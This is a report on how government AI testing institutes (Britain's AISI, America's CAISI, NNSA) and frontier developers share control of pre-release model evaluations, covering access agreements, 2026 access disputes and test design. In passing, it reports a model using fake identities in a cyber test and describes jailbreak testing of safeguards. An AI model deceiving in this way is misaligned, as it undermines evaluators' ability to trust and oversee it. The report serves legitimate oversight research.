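# Joint AI evaluations by government testing institutes and frontier developers: who controls test design, interpretation and publication

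## The institutes, the developers and the stages of a joint evaluation

In a joint AI evaluation, a government body and the company that built an AI model both take part in testing it. The practice dates from 2023, when the British and American governments each set up an office to study the most capable models. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, in which government staff test a model before the public can use it. They look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a weapon.

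Developers take part voluntarily, so testers cannot demand access as an inspector with a warrant could. The most important public bodies here are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart in the Commerce Department (CAISI), and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile.

### AISI

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to the government's register of public bodies, it became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping its initials. With the new name came a greater focus on crime and national security. Computer Weekly reported that the institute would work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory, draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, and run a criminal misuse team jointly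 with the Home Office. Ministers took bias and free speech off its list of concerns, but they still worried that a model might be dangerous without any criminal misusing it. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in a letter about the institute that risks could come from the models themselves.

The AI Security Institute describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". An earlier DSIT procurement notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI*, said the mission was to "minimise the surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. Both describe an advisory role. On 29 November 2026, for example, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read passages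 aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

AISI's place in government changed in the summer of 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* set out how ministers would break up DSIT and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to seek growth from AI, so the people who test models and the people who promote their use now work quite close together. An earlier plan would have given the institute more independence. eWeek reported that Kyle had told technology executives that a coming AI bill would make it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

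The AI Security Institute (AISI) is well funded by the standards of the field. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, it will receive £240 million within a settlement that runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If that covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million. The package also includes up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, but those are for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

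Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies at the frontier. Two years later, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the blogger oliritchie was still urging a Burnham government to keep that promise. In September 2026 a committee chair asked ministers, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

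### CAISI

The American office began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The latest change is part of a wider switch in vocabulary. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. CAISI is the simplest abbreviation to use for the office's whole history.

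CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI systems, a role that involves liaison as much as testing. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

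ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and calls the office tiny. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. CAISI officials have begun to report informally to a White House office as well. OpenAI, whose products CAISI examines, has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support, which suggests that developers benefit from the testing.

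CAISI has no power to demand a model either. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing before release. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has stronger powers. Mills also reports that in the same month the department told Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their protections. An export licence is not a test, and CAISI did not issue the order, but developers negotiating with CAISI know that it belongs to the department that did.

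Congress may yet change the law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One would require a licence for each release, which they say would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, developers are under pressure to take part in evaluations even though the law makes them voluntary.

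### NNSA

The National Nuclear Security Administration is much older and larger than CAISI, and AI is a small part of its work. It began work in 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency within the Energy Department. It maintains nuclear weapons, supplies reactors to the navy, and works against proliferation and nuclear terrorism. Its budget was about $24 billion in fiscal year 2024, over two thousand times CAISI's. Fewer than 2,000 federal employees oversee tens of thousands of contractors at sites such as the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories.

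NNSA cannot approve or forbid an AI model, but secrecy law gives it leverage. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who wrote it down, and the Energy Department decides who may see it. A private company therefore needs people with security clearances, which NNSA has, to draw up a list of dangerous nuclear questions with the correct answers and check its model against the list.

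### One evaluation from beginning to end

An evaluation is a test in which someone gives a model a set of tasks under stated conditions and scores the results by a fixed rule. Suppose a developer has trained a new model, and a government institute wants to know whether the model would help a criminal attack a company's network.

The first step in a joint evaluation is to choose which risk to test. Cyberattack is an obvious candidate in 2026. In *AI cyber threats*, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that new models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise. But choosing one risk leaves out others, since a test of network intrusion does not measure the risk of fraud or biological weapons.

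Engineers then write the tasks. They might build a mock company network and lay out 20 steps between a first foothold on an employee's laptop and the theft of the customer database. AISI has a real test of this kind, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The campaign group PauseAI notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete it. The institute can bring in others to help with this work, and AISI has advertised for an outside partner to help evaluate cyber and autonomous capabilities.

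The institute must then obtain the model and decide which version to test. Publicly released models come with safeguards, which are measures to stop them from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. If the fictional model refuses at step one, the testers learn nothing about whether it could have reached step 20. For this reason, NIST explains, developers frequently supply CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none. To test the safeguards themselves, the institute needs the version that customers will get. A model can do badly on one test and well on the other, so a report that doesn't specify the version is nearly useless.

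Elicitation means using prompts, tools and sometimes extra training to bring out a model's best performance. Say the testers first allow each attempt a small compute budget, and none of ten attempts gets past step 8. They then raise the budget tenfold, and the same model steals the database from the same network in two of ten attempts. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which AISI argued that nobody should interpret a cyber result without considering the compute budget, and that low-budget tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model.

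Scoring is mostly mechanical, but the larger runs yield more than one number. A model that completes the attack in two of ten attempts has a success rate of 20 per cent, while its average attempt might reach step 12 of 20. The second figure may seem more or less worrying than the first, depending on the reader's concerns. Someone should also read the logs, because the model may have reached the database through a mistake in the mock network that no real company would have made.

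People then have to decide what the score means, and the logs alone can't determine how to weigh the reasons for and against alarm. At a success rate of 20 per cent, a criminal who tries once will fail four times out of five, but ten independent tries with the same chance give a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, of succeeding at least once. On the other hand, the mock network had no security staff watching for intruders, and a rival model already on sale might do just as well, in which case holding this one back would protect few people.

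In Britain, the developer decides whether to respond to the result by delaying the release, strengthening the filters and testing again, or going ahead. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) includes a message from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asking companies not to release a system if they cannot adequately control the risks.

The last stage is publication. The developer usually gives its account in a system card, the document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The institute may publish a full report, a paragraph in the system card, or nothing. If the fictional system card reported the first set of runs, with no successes in ten, and omitted the computing budget, it would contain no false statements but would still mislead readers about the model.

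### What each side needs from the other

Once a model is on sale, a government can buy access like any other customer and run whatever tests it likes. But it cannot buy access before release or with the safeguards off. It also cannot buy the developer's internal information about how the model was built and how it behaved in earlier tests, or the time of the engineers who know its quirks. AISI has recruited strong people, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it pays less than the private sector.

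Developers lack knowledge that governments keep secret. Evaluators need to know the right answer to a question about a weapon to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and government evaluators can take part through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies. AISI has links to defence and cyber security experts. Governments also bring public authority. A minister can warn hospitals and banks about a new capability and expect them to listen, and a public institute's finding is more credible than a company's verdict on its own product. Developers want that credibility, which gives them good reason to cooperate and to care how the findings are worded.

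The institute needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, but British law does not require the developer to wait for the institute's results before releasing it.

### Tests, shared tests and shared safeguards

Official announcements tend to use "partnership" and "collaboration" for very different arrangements. NIST's May 2026 announcement describes one set of agreements covering pre-deployment evaluations, research, information-sharing and voluntary product improvements. AISI has extended its work with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum of understanding, which is a written statement of intended cooperation that courts usually cannot enforce.

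In a government test of a company's model, the institute writes, runs and scores the tasks, while the developer supplies the model and perhaps some technical help. The fictional developer above might not see the mock network until the results come in.

When an institute and a developer design a test together, the developer's engineers help choose the tasks, the conditions or the scoring rule. This can improve the test, because the engineers know where the model is likely to fail for trivial reasons. But they also learn what the test contains and could prepare the model for it.

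A jointly built safeguard provides protection but does not measure the model's abilities. The main example is the nuclear classifier from Anthropic and NNSA, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones. Someone still has to evaluate the classifier, for instance by counting the dangerous conversations it misses. If its builders do this, the evaluation is no more independent than the construction was.

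Real cases mix these arrangements. Broadly defined, a joint evaluation is any test in which both the government body and the developer shape at least one stage, from the choice of risk to the published result. A government test therefore becomes joint as soon as the developer negotiates the wording of the findings, and the label alone doesn't show who was in control. To find out, one has to ask who could decide, who could veto and who could see the evidence at each stage. These may be different parties. In the invented cyber test, the institute decided on the tasks, but the developer could have stopped the exercise by sending the model a week too late, and a customer who had only the system card would have seen neither the logs nor the size of the computing budget.

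## Access: what the agreements promise and who can withhold a model

Since 2023, developers have promised government institutes access to their models in a summit statement, memoranda with the British government and agreements with the US government. Nothing public suggests that an institute could enforce these promises in court, and outsiders have seen few of the practical terms.

### The promises of 2023

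In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. On the last day of the first AI Safety Summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park that November, a group of governments, including those of Britain and the United States, agreed with the leading developers to work together on testing new models before and after release. The chair's statement of the agreement, which the UK published, sets no timetable and has no terms on which version of a model a developer should supply, what the testers must keep secret, who may publish the results or how a company can withdraw.

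In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers were pressing Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) to explain what its tests involved, how long they would take and how companies would get feedback. In April Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to pre-release testing, on its Gemini models. OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models without having shown them to AISI, and Anthropic had done the same in March. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Companies also feared that other governments might ask for the same access they gave Britain.

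Politico relied partly on unnamed sources, and AISI was only a few months old. Because the Bletchley statement set no deadline, it is hard to say that any company had broken it by April 2024. But most had not yet done what it described, and they suffered no penalty.

Access improved that summer. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and AISI passed its results to the American institute under a memorandum that the two governments had signed in April. In this early case the British tested an American model and then informed the Americans, whereas in September 2026 the White House would ask for the Americans to come first.

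### The American agreements of August 2024

CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. NIST announced them in a press release without publishing the texts. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, gives the best official description since then. Under the agreements, NIST would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release.

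Someone has to decide which models count as "major", because developers release many models and most are small updates or cheaper variants. If the agreements settle this, the public cannot see how. The announcement also did not say how long before release developers should provide a model, whether its safeguards would be off, or how either side could end the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers.

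### The British memoranda

The British government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, one with OpenAI that July and one with Google DeepMind in December. It published all three on its website, so its record on publication is better than the American government's. But the documents contain little about testing, because they are mainly about economic cooperation. Anthropic's covers the use of its Claude models in public services, and OpenAI's covers public services and investment in data centres. AISI appears in them as one part of a wider relationship with a company that might also become a government supplier. This report returns later to whether such ties make testers more lenient.

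On security, the OpenAI memorandum promises more sharing of technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind went further in a separate research memorandum with the institute. The company's announcement said it would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two would publish joint reports. This promise of research access is useful, but it does not commit the company to submitting every new model for testing before release.

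None of the three published memoranda sets a number of days for pre-release testing or obliges a developer to supply a model without safeguards. AISI was already testing models from all three companies before they signed, so the working terms must be in undisclosed documents or practices.

### The American agreements of May 2026

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing its partners to five. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST said was done to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that these two partnerships were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs". The wording suggests that these agreements, too, are memoranda and not contracts.

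The government has not released the text of either the old or the new agreements, so outsiders cannot compare them. The official announcement does show a change of purpose, since NIST lists understanding international AI competition among the aims, alongside understanding what the models can do. An office with that aim will want to see American models early even when it has no particular worry about their safety.

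The announcement describes how the testing works in more detail than its 2024 predecessor did, including the reduced safeguards and classified settings mentioned earlier. But NIST says only that developers "frequently" reduce the safeguards, so in some cases a developer may have supplied just the protected version, and NIST does not explain who decides. It adds that the agreements were drafted flexibly enough to allow a quick response to new advances, which might mean that the parties can change the terms as they go.

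| Agreement | Full text public? | Access promised | Reduced safeguards | Classified testing | Confidentiality, duration, exit and publication rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Yes | Joint work on testing before and after release | No terms | No terms | No terms |
| US with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | No | Major new models, before and after release | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
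| UK with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes, for the three main memoranda | Cooperation with AISI, with no testing schedule | No obligation | No testing terms | Non-binding; no detailed terms for testing |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026, and the two renegotiated agreements | No | Evaluation before and after release | Frequently supplied | Supported | Undisclosed |

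The last column matters most in a dispute. The public does not know, for example, whether a developer could withdraw its model, insist on reading the report first or stop CAISI from publishing if it disliked CAISI's early findings two weeks before a launch.

According to Axios, CAISI's May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering executive action, including the pre-clearance of new models. The prospect of compulsory checks may have given the three companies a reason to sign up for voluntary ones, though none has said that this was why it signed.

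### Executive Order 14409

The executive action came four weeks later and was weaker than some had expected. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, calls it a scaled-back version of a draft that President Trump was due to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Trump signed the new version in private on 2 June.

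The order's official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending government computers. Section 3 deals with access to new models and applies to a "covered frontier model", a term the order leaves officials to define. They were to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and decide how well a model must perform to count as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

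The order covers models that are good at hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into networks. Because the tests are classified, a developer may not know exactly how good at hacking a model must be for the order to cover it. Officials are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

A developer that chooses to take part first asks the government, while the model is still in development, whether the model meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

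The government's window of up to 30 days ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a few banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else in November, the window would open at the beginning of September at the earliest. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered five would still be within the order's terms. BGR expected some disagreement about the length of the window but thought the voluntary framework was a workable starting point.

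Several agencies share responsibility for the review. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, were to design the framework. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, was only one of those they had to consult. In May, NIST had described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government, but a month later the order gave the central decision to an intelligence agency and did not mention CAISI in section 3. The order also does not name the agency whose staff would test a covered model during the 30 days.

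The order provides for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property, limits on use and safeguards against leaks by insiders, but it has no terms on publishing results. A closing clause says that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked could not sue under the order alone.

The review does not give the government power to block a release. Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under the order, a developer could release a model on day 31 even if the NSA found it alarming on day 29. But section 5 of the Federal Register text preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export controls, so any existing power to block a release remains.

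The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the problem. The order also provided no new money. The Service sees drawbacks for developers that do join. They may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own safety tests, and government systems holding such details in one place would be an attractive target for spies.

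Officials had until 1 August to produce the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that they had finished it and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. The official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, adds that the tests measure what a model could do in an attack before its release, and that participation is voluntary for developers. The order had already made both points clear. The White House has not published the framework, so the threshold, the length of a typical review and the rules for choosing partners are still unknown.

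### Export controls and approved partners

Before officials finished the voluntary framework, the government had shown that it could stop a release by other means. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The two models share the same architecture, according to Quartz. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers that block answers in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 went without some of those restrictions to separately vetted organisations only. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other outside groups had spent thousands of hours trying to break the models' safeguards before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats them all.

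A few days after the launch, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls described earlier, despite that testing. Anthropic said it had to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

A ban on foreign nationals would, on its face, also cover AISI's British staff. Anthropic mentions no exception for allied governments in its account, though there may have been one. If there was none, AISI lost the right to use the two models a few days after launch, having helped test them beforehand.

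The government relaxed the controls in stages. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to trusted cyber defenders while Fable 5 stayed under restriction. Fable 5 had more safeguards, but it was a product for sale to the public, so the government could not name its users as it could for Mythos 5. Anthropic dates the approval for a set of US organisations to 26 June and the end of the controls on both models to 30 June.

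In July the access question shifted from whole models to lists of customers. Anthropic had been choosing which organisations could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that both partner lists now needed government approval under a programme named Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

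CNBC's report that the White House was dictating access relied on only two unnamed sources and deserves some caution. It is consistent with the published order, under which developers and the government choose trusted partners together. The dispute is over what happens when the two sides disagree. A company that had seen Commerce shut down two of Anthropic's models in June might well feel pressure to follow a White House suggestion, even if the framework was voluntary on paper.

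### How AISI lost access in September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the company had not given the model to AISI beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Jones (2026) noted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that only American vetting organisations had received it. Anthropic's announcement said the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

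According to TechSpot, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale, and Mythos 5.1 is a version of the same underlying model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and scientific work. AISI could therefore still buy access to Fable 5.1, but its safeguards would make it harder to measure what the model could do in an attack.

Anthropic gave no reason for leaving AISI out. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) points out that in July AISI had documented Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cyber test, which was bad publicity for Anthropic. Anthropic has not linked that finding to AISI's exclusion, and later reports offer a better explanation. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to collaborate closely with industry, including Anthropic, to make models safer.

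OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test its Astra model that same week. According to Jones, OpenAI rates Astra's cybersecurity capability as "critical". IBTimes UK also found that other companies were still giving the institute access before release. So either there was no general ban on sharing powerful models with Britain in early September, or OpenAI had met a condition for sharing that Anthropic had not.

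On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico could not get a comment from Anthropic, nor Bloomberg from OpenAI, and both outlets heard nothing back from the White House.

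*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the models launched that week. If that is right, part of the request is puzzling, because the companies had already announced those models when the news came out. The request would still have mattered for versions with reduced safeguards and for the companies' next planned releases.

A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, also reports this reason. The official added that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

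The security argument has some force, but it justifies only a short delay. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the government has good reason to want its own systems patched before more people can use the model. That is a much stronger reason to delay access for commercial customers than for an allied government's testers, who might find flaws that the Americans had missed. The appeal to nationality concerns who gets access first, and it would apply equally to a harmless model.

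The claim that this had always been the policy is harder to judge. AISI had tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Astra before their release. That is consistent with a rule that American agencies go first, provided they had finished with those models in time, but not with a rule that AISI must wait until after launch. In practice, the two rules can have the same effect. If the American review takes up the whole period between the end of training and the release, AISI cannot test the model before release under either rule.

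Executive Order 14409 may have helped produce this result. It gives the US government access to a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", and a role in choosing those partners. The order does not mention foreign institutes. But if officials regarded AISI as a trusted partner, the September request would have applied the framework to Britain, and Washington would have a say in whether and when AISI received a covered model. The framework's text might settle whether AISI counts as a trusted partner.

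AISI's public response was restrained. Stan reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access to Anthropic's model. The institute had no statutory right to the model, so it could not take legal action against either company, and a public quarrel with Anthropic would have made little sense if the White House was withholding Mythos 5.1.

### How AISI got it back

Ministers took the matter up with Washington instead. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, summarises the Telegraph's account that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes. The Reuters version, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*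 (2026), describes the change as permission for American developers to give AISI early access. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The Telegraph's report came seventeen days after Politico's. The restriction may have lasted longer than that, because nobody has published the date of the original request, and Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 about three weeks before the public heard of it. The restriction may also have ended shortly before the Telegraph found out.

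The accounts differ on how firm the restriction was. The Straits Times and Politico call it a request, while Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing and that this prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. "Request" seems the safer word, because no report identifies a legal instrument behind the restriction, whereas the June export controls had one. Butcher also includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could test again, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company, Alphabet, so it is less clearly covered by a policy about "American companies". The White House may have asked more developers than Politico knew about, or Butcher's later summary may be imprecise.

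The terms of the restored access are just as unclear. Neither The Straits Times nor Butcher reports that AISI received Mythos 5.1, or explains whether American agencies would still test each model first. The reversal came while the two governments were moving apart on regulation. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's story, Narayan was due to say in a speech that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump had recently presided as AI companies signed a self-regulation accord. But The Straits Times notes that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

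### Who could say no, and when

From the Bletchley summit until the spring of 2026, developers controlled access to their models. The clearest evidence is that in the first months, several companies released models, or prepared to, without showing them to AISI first. The later agreements made testing more routine, and CAISI's 40-odd evaluations show that companies often agreed to it, but nothing public in those agreements took away their ability to refuse.

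In June 2026 the American government clearly took control of access for a few weeks. The Commerce Department acted under export law, and Anthropic withdrew two products from all its users, including those in the United States. Control seems to have been shared from July onward, because the companies still built the models and proposed the partners, but the White House had to approve the lists of partners, if CNBC's sources are right.

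It is hardest to judge who withheld access in early September. Anthropic did not send Mythos 5.1 to AISI, and it has never publicly said that the government told it not to. But it had limited the model to American organisations and was coordinating any wider access with the government. Politico later reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the White House's request, which makes it likely that the decision came at least partly from Washington. By 24 September the White House was clearly trying to decide when AISI could test, but it depended on the companies to comply. There is no public confirmation that OpenAI complied.

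Since October, the White House has again allowed developers to give AISI their models, and developers can also refuse. AISI never controlled access to an unreleased American model, and the same was largely true of CAISI. The Commerce Department, using its export powers, and the National Cyber Director's office made the two strongest interventions, and neither intervention required CAISI to have tested anything.

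## Test design: who chooses the risks, the tasks and the conditions

AISI and CAISI have mostly chosen the risks and tasks themselves when measuring what a model can do. Developers have had more influence over which version of the model the testers receive and, in tests of safeguards, over what counts as a failure.

The most detailed public record comes from the institutes' two joint evaluations in late 2024. Under the names they then used, they published a report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and one on OpenAI's o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both models are long out of date, but the reports explain the choices behind each score. Each institute ran its own tests, discussed methods and findings with the other, and gave the developer its first results before the release.

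### The risks

In a review of its first year, AISI listed the subjects of its tests as cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. It had spent thousands of hours building its own tests. It also chose which models to examine, and said it concentrated on those likely to match or beat the best existing systems. A developer can still withhold a model that AISI would choose to test, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

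The Sonnet test covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 test left out safeguards, possibly because OpenAI had supplied a version without all the protections it planned for the public release. The institutes do not give a reason.

The tests left large gaps within each subject. In the Sonnet test, AISI did not assess three of the nine kinds of cyber skill it had identified as ones that might matter to an attacker: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), writing malicious code, and knowledge of critical national infrastructure. In biology, CAISI tested whether a model could help with ordinary laboratory research and did not ask about weapons. AISI withheld its biology findings, so readers cannot tell whether it asked about them.

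Developers have more say in research partnerships. AISI says its partnership with Google DeepMind includes research on monitoring a model's written reasoning and on the effect of AI on the economy. In May 2026 AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. AISI and each developer presumably agree on the subjects, but neither announcement explains what happens if they disagree.

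### The tasks

CAISI relied on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that anyone can use to compare models. For cybersecurity it used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions. For biology it used five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of research skills, and for AI development it used MLAgentBench, in which a model has to improve another machine learning system. CAISI fixed bugs in some of the challenges, dropped four of the 13 MLAgentBench tasks and wrote fuller instructions for the rest.

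AISI's cyber test had 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 private. In each, the model had to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in a target computer system. Experts inside and outside the institute wrote the private challenges, and reviewers rated the difficulty of all 47. The difficulty scale rose from technical non-expert (such as a software engineer who knows little about security) to apprentice (one to three years' experience), practitioner and expert. It also had two higher levels for nation states, but AISI had no tasks that hard.

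AISI also consulted the Home Office on a private set of 115 requests for help with crime, and the Home Office suggested new items and better wording.

Neither report mentions Anthropic or OpenAI choosing tasks for the test of its own model. But OpenAI had some indirect influence on AISI's test of software and reasoning skills. Just over half of the test's 14 groups of tasks came from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and one, Bugged Tools, came from OpenAI's public collection of tests. Bugged Tools checks whether a model notices that a software tool has given it a wrong answer. Any advantage OpenAI had from writing it did not show in the results, as o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, against 72% for the upgraded Sonnet.

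### The version, the prompting and the budget

That result may be partly explained by the version of o1 that OpenAI supplied, an early one that had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests. OpenAI's choice of version may therefore have affected the scores even though the institutes controlled the tasks.

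Both institutes tested the models as agents, giving them tools and letting them work in steps. At each step, the testers' software sent the model the task and a record of what it had done so far, ran the command the model proposed, and returned the result. Before the main test, staff tried this on a separate set of practice tasks, read the logs and fixed problems that were holding the model back.

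This is the elicitation described earlier, and it matters because a model's success in a test is stronger evidence than its failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a model's successes as a lower bound on its abilities. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but if it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions.

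In the first test, the institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the old and upgraded versions of Sonnet. They considered this cautious because it made them less likely to miss a large jump in the new model's abilities, but it also gave Sonnet an advantage over the OpenAI models. In December, AISI tried its software and reasoning agent on Sonnet and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and fixed serious faults, but did no further tuning to raise scores.

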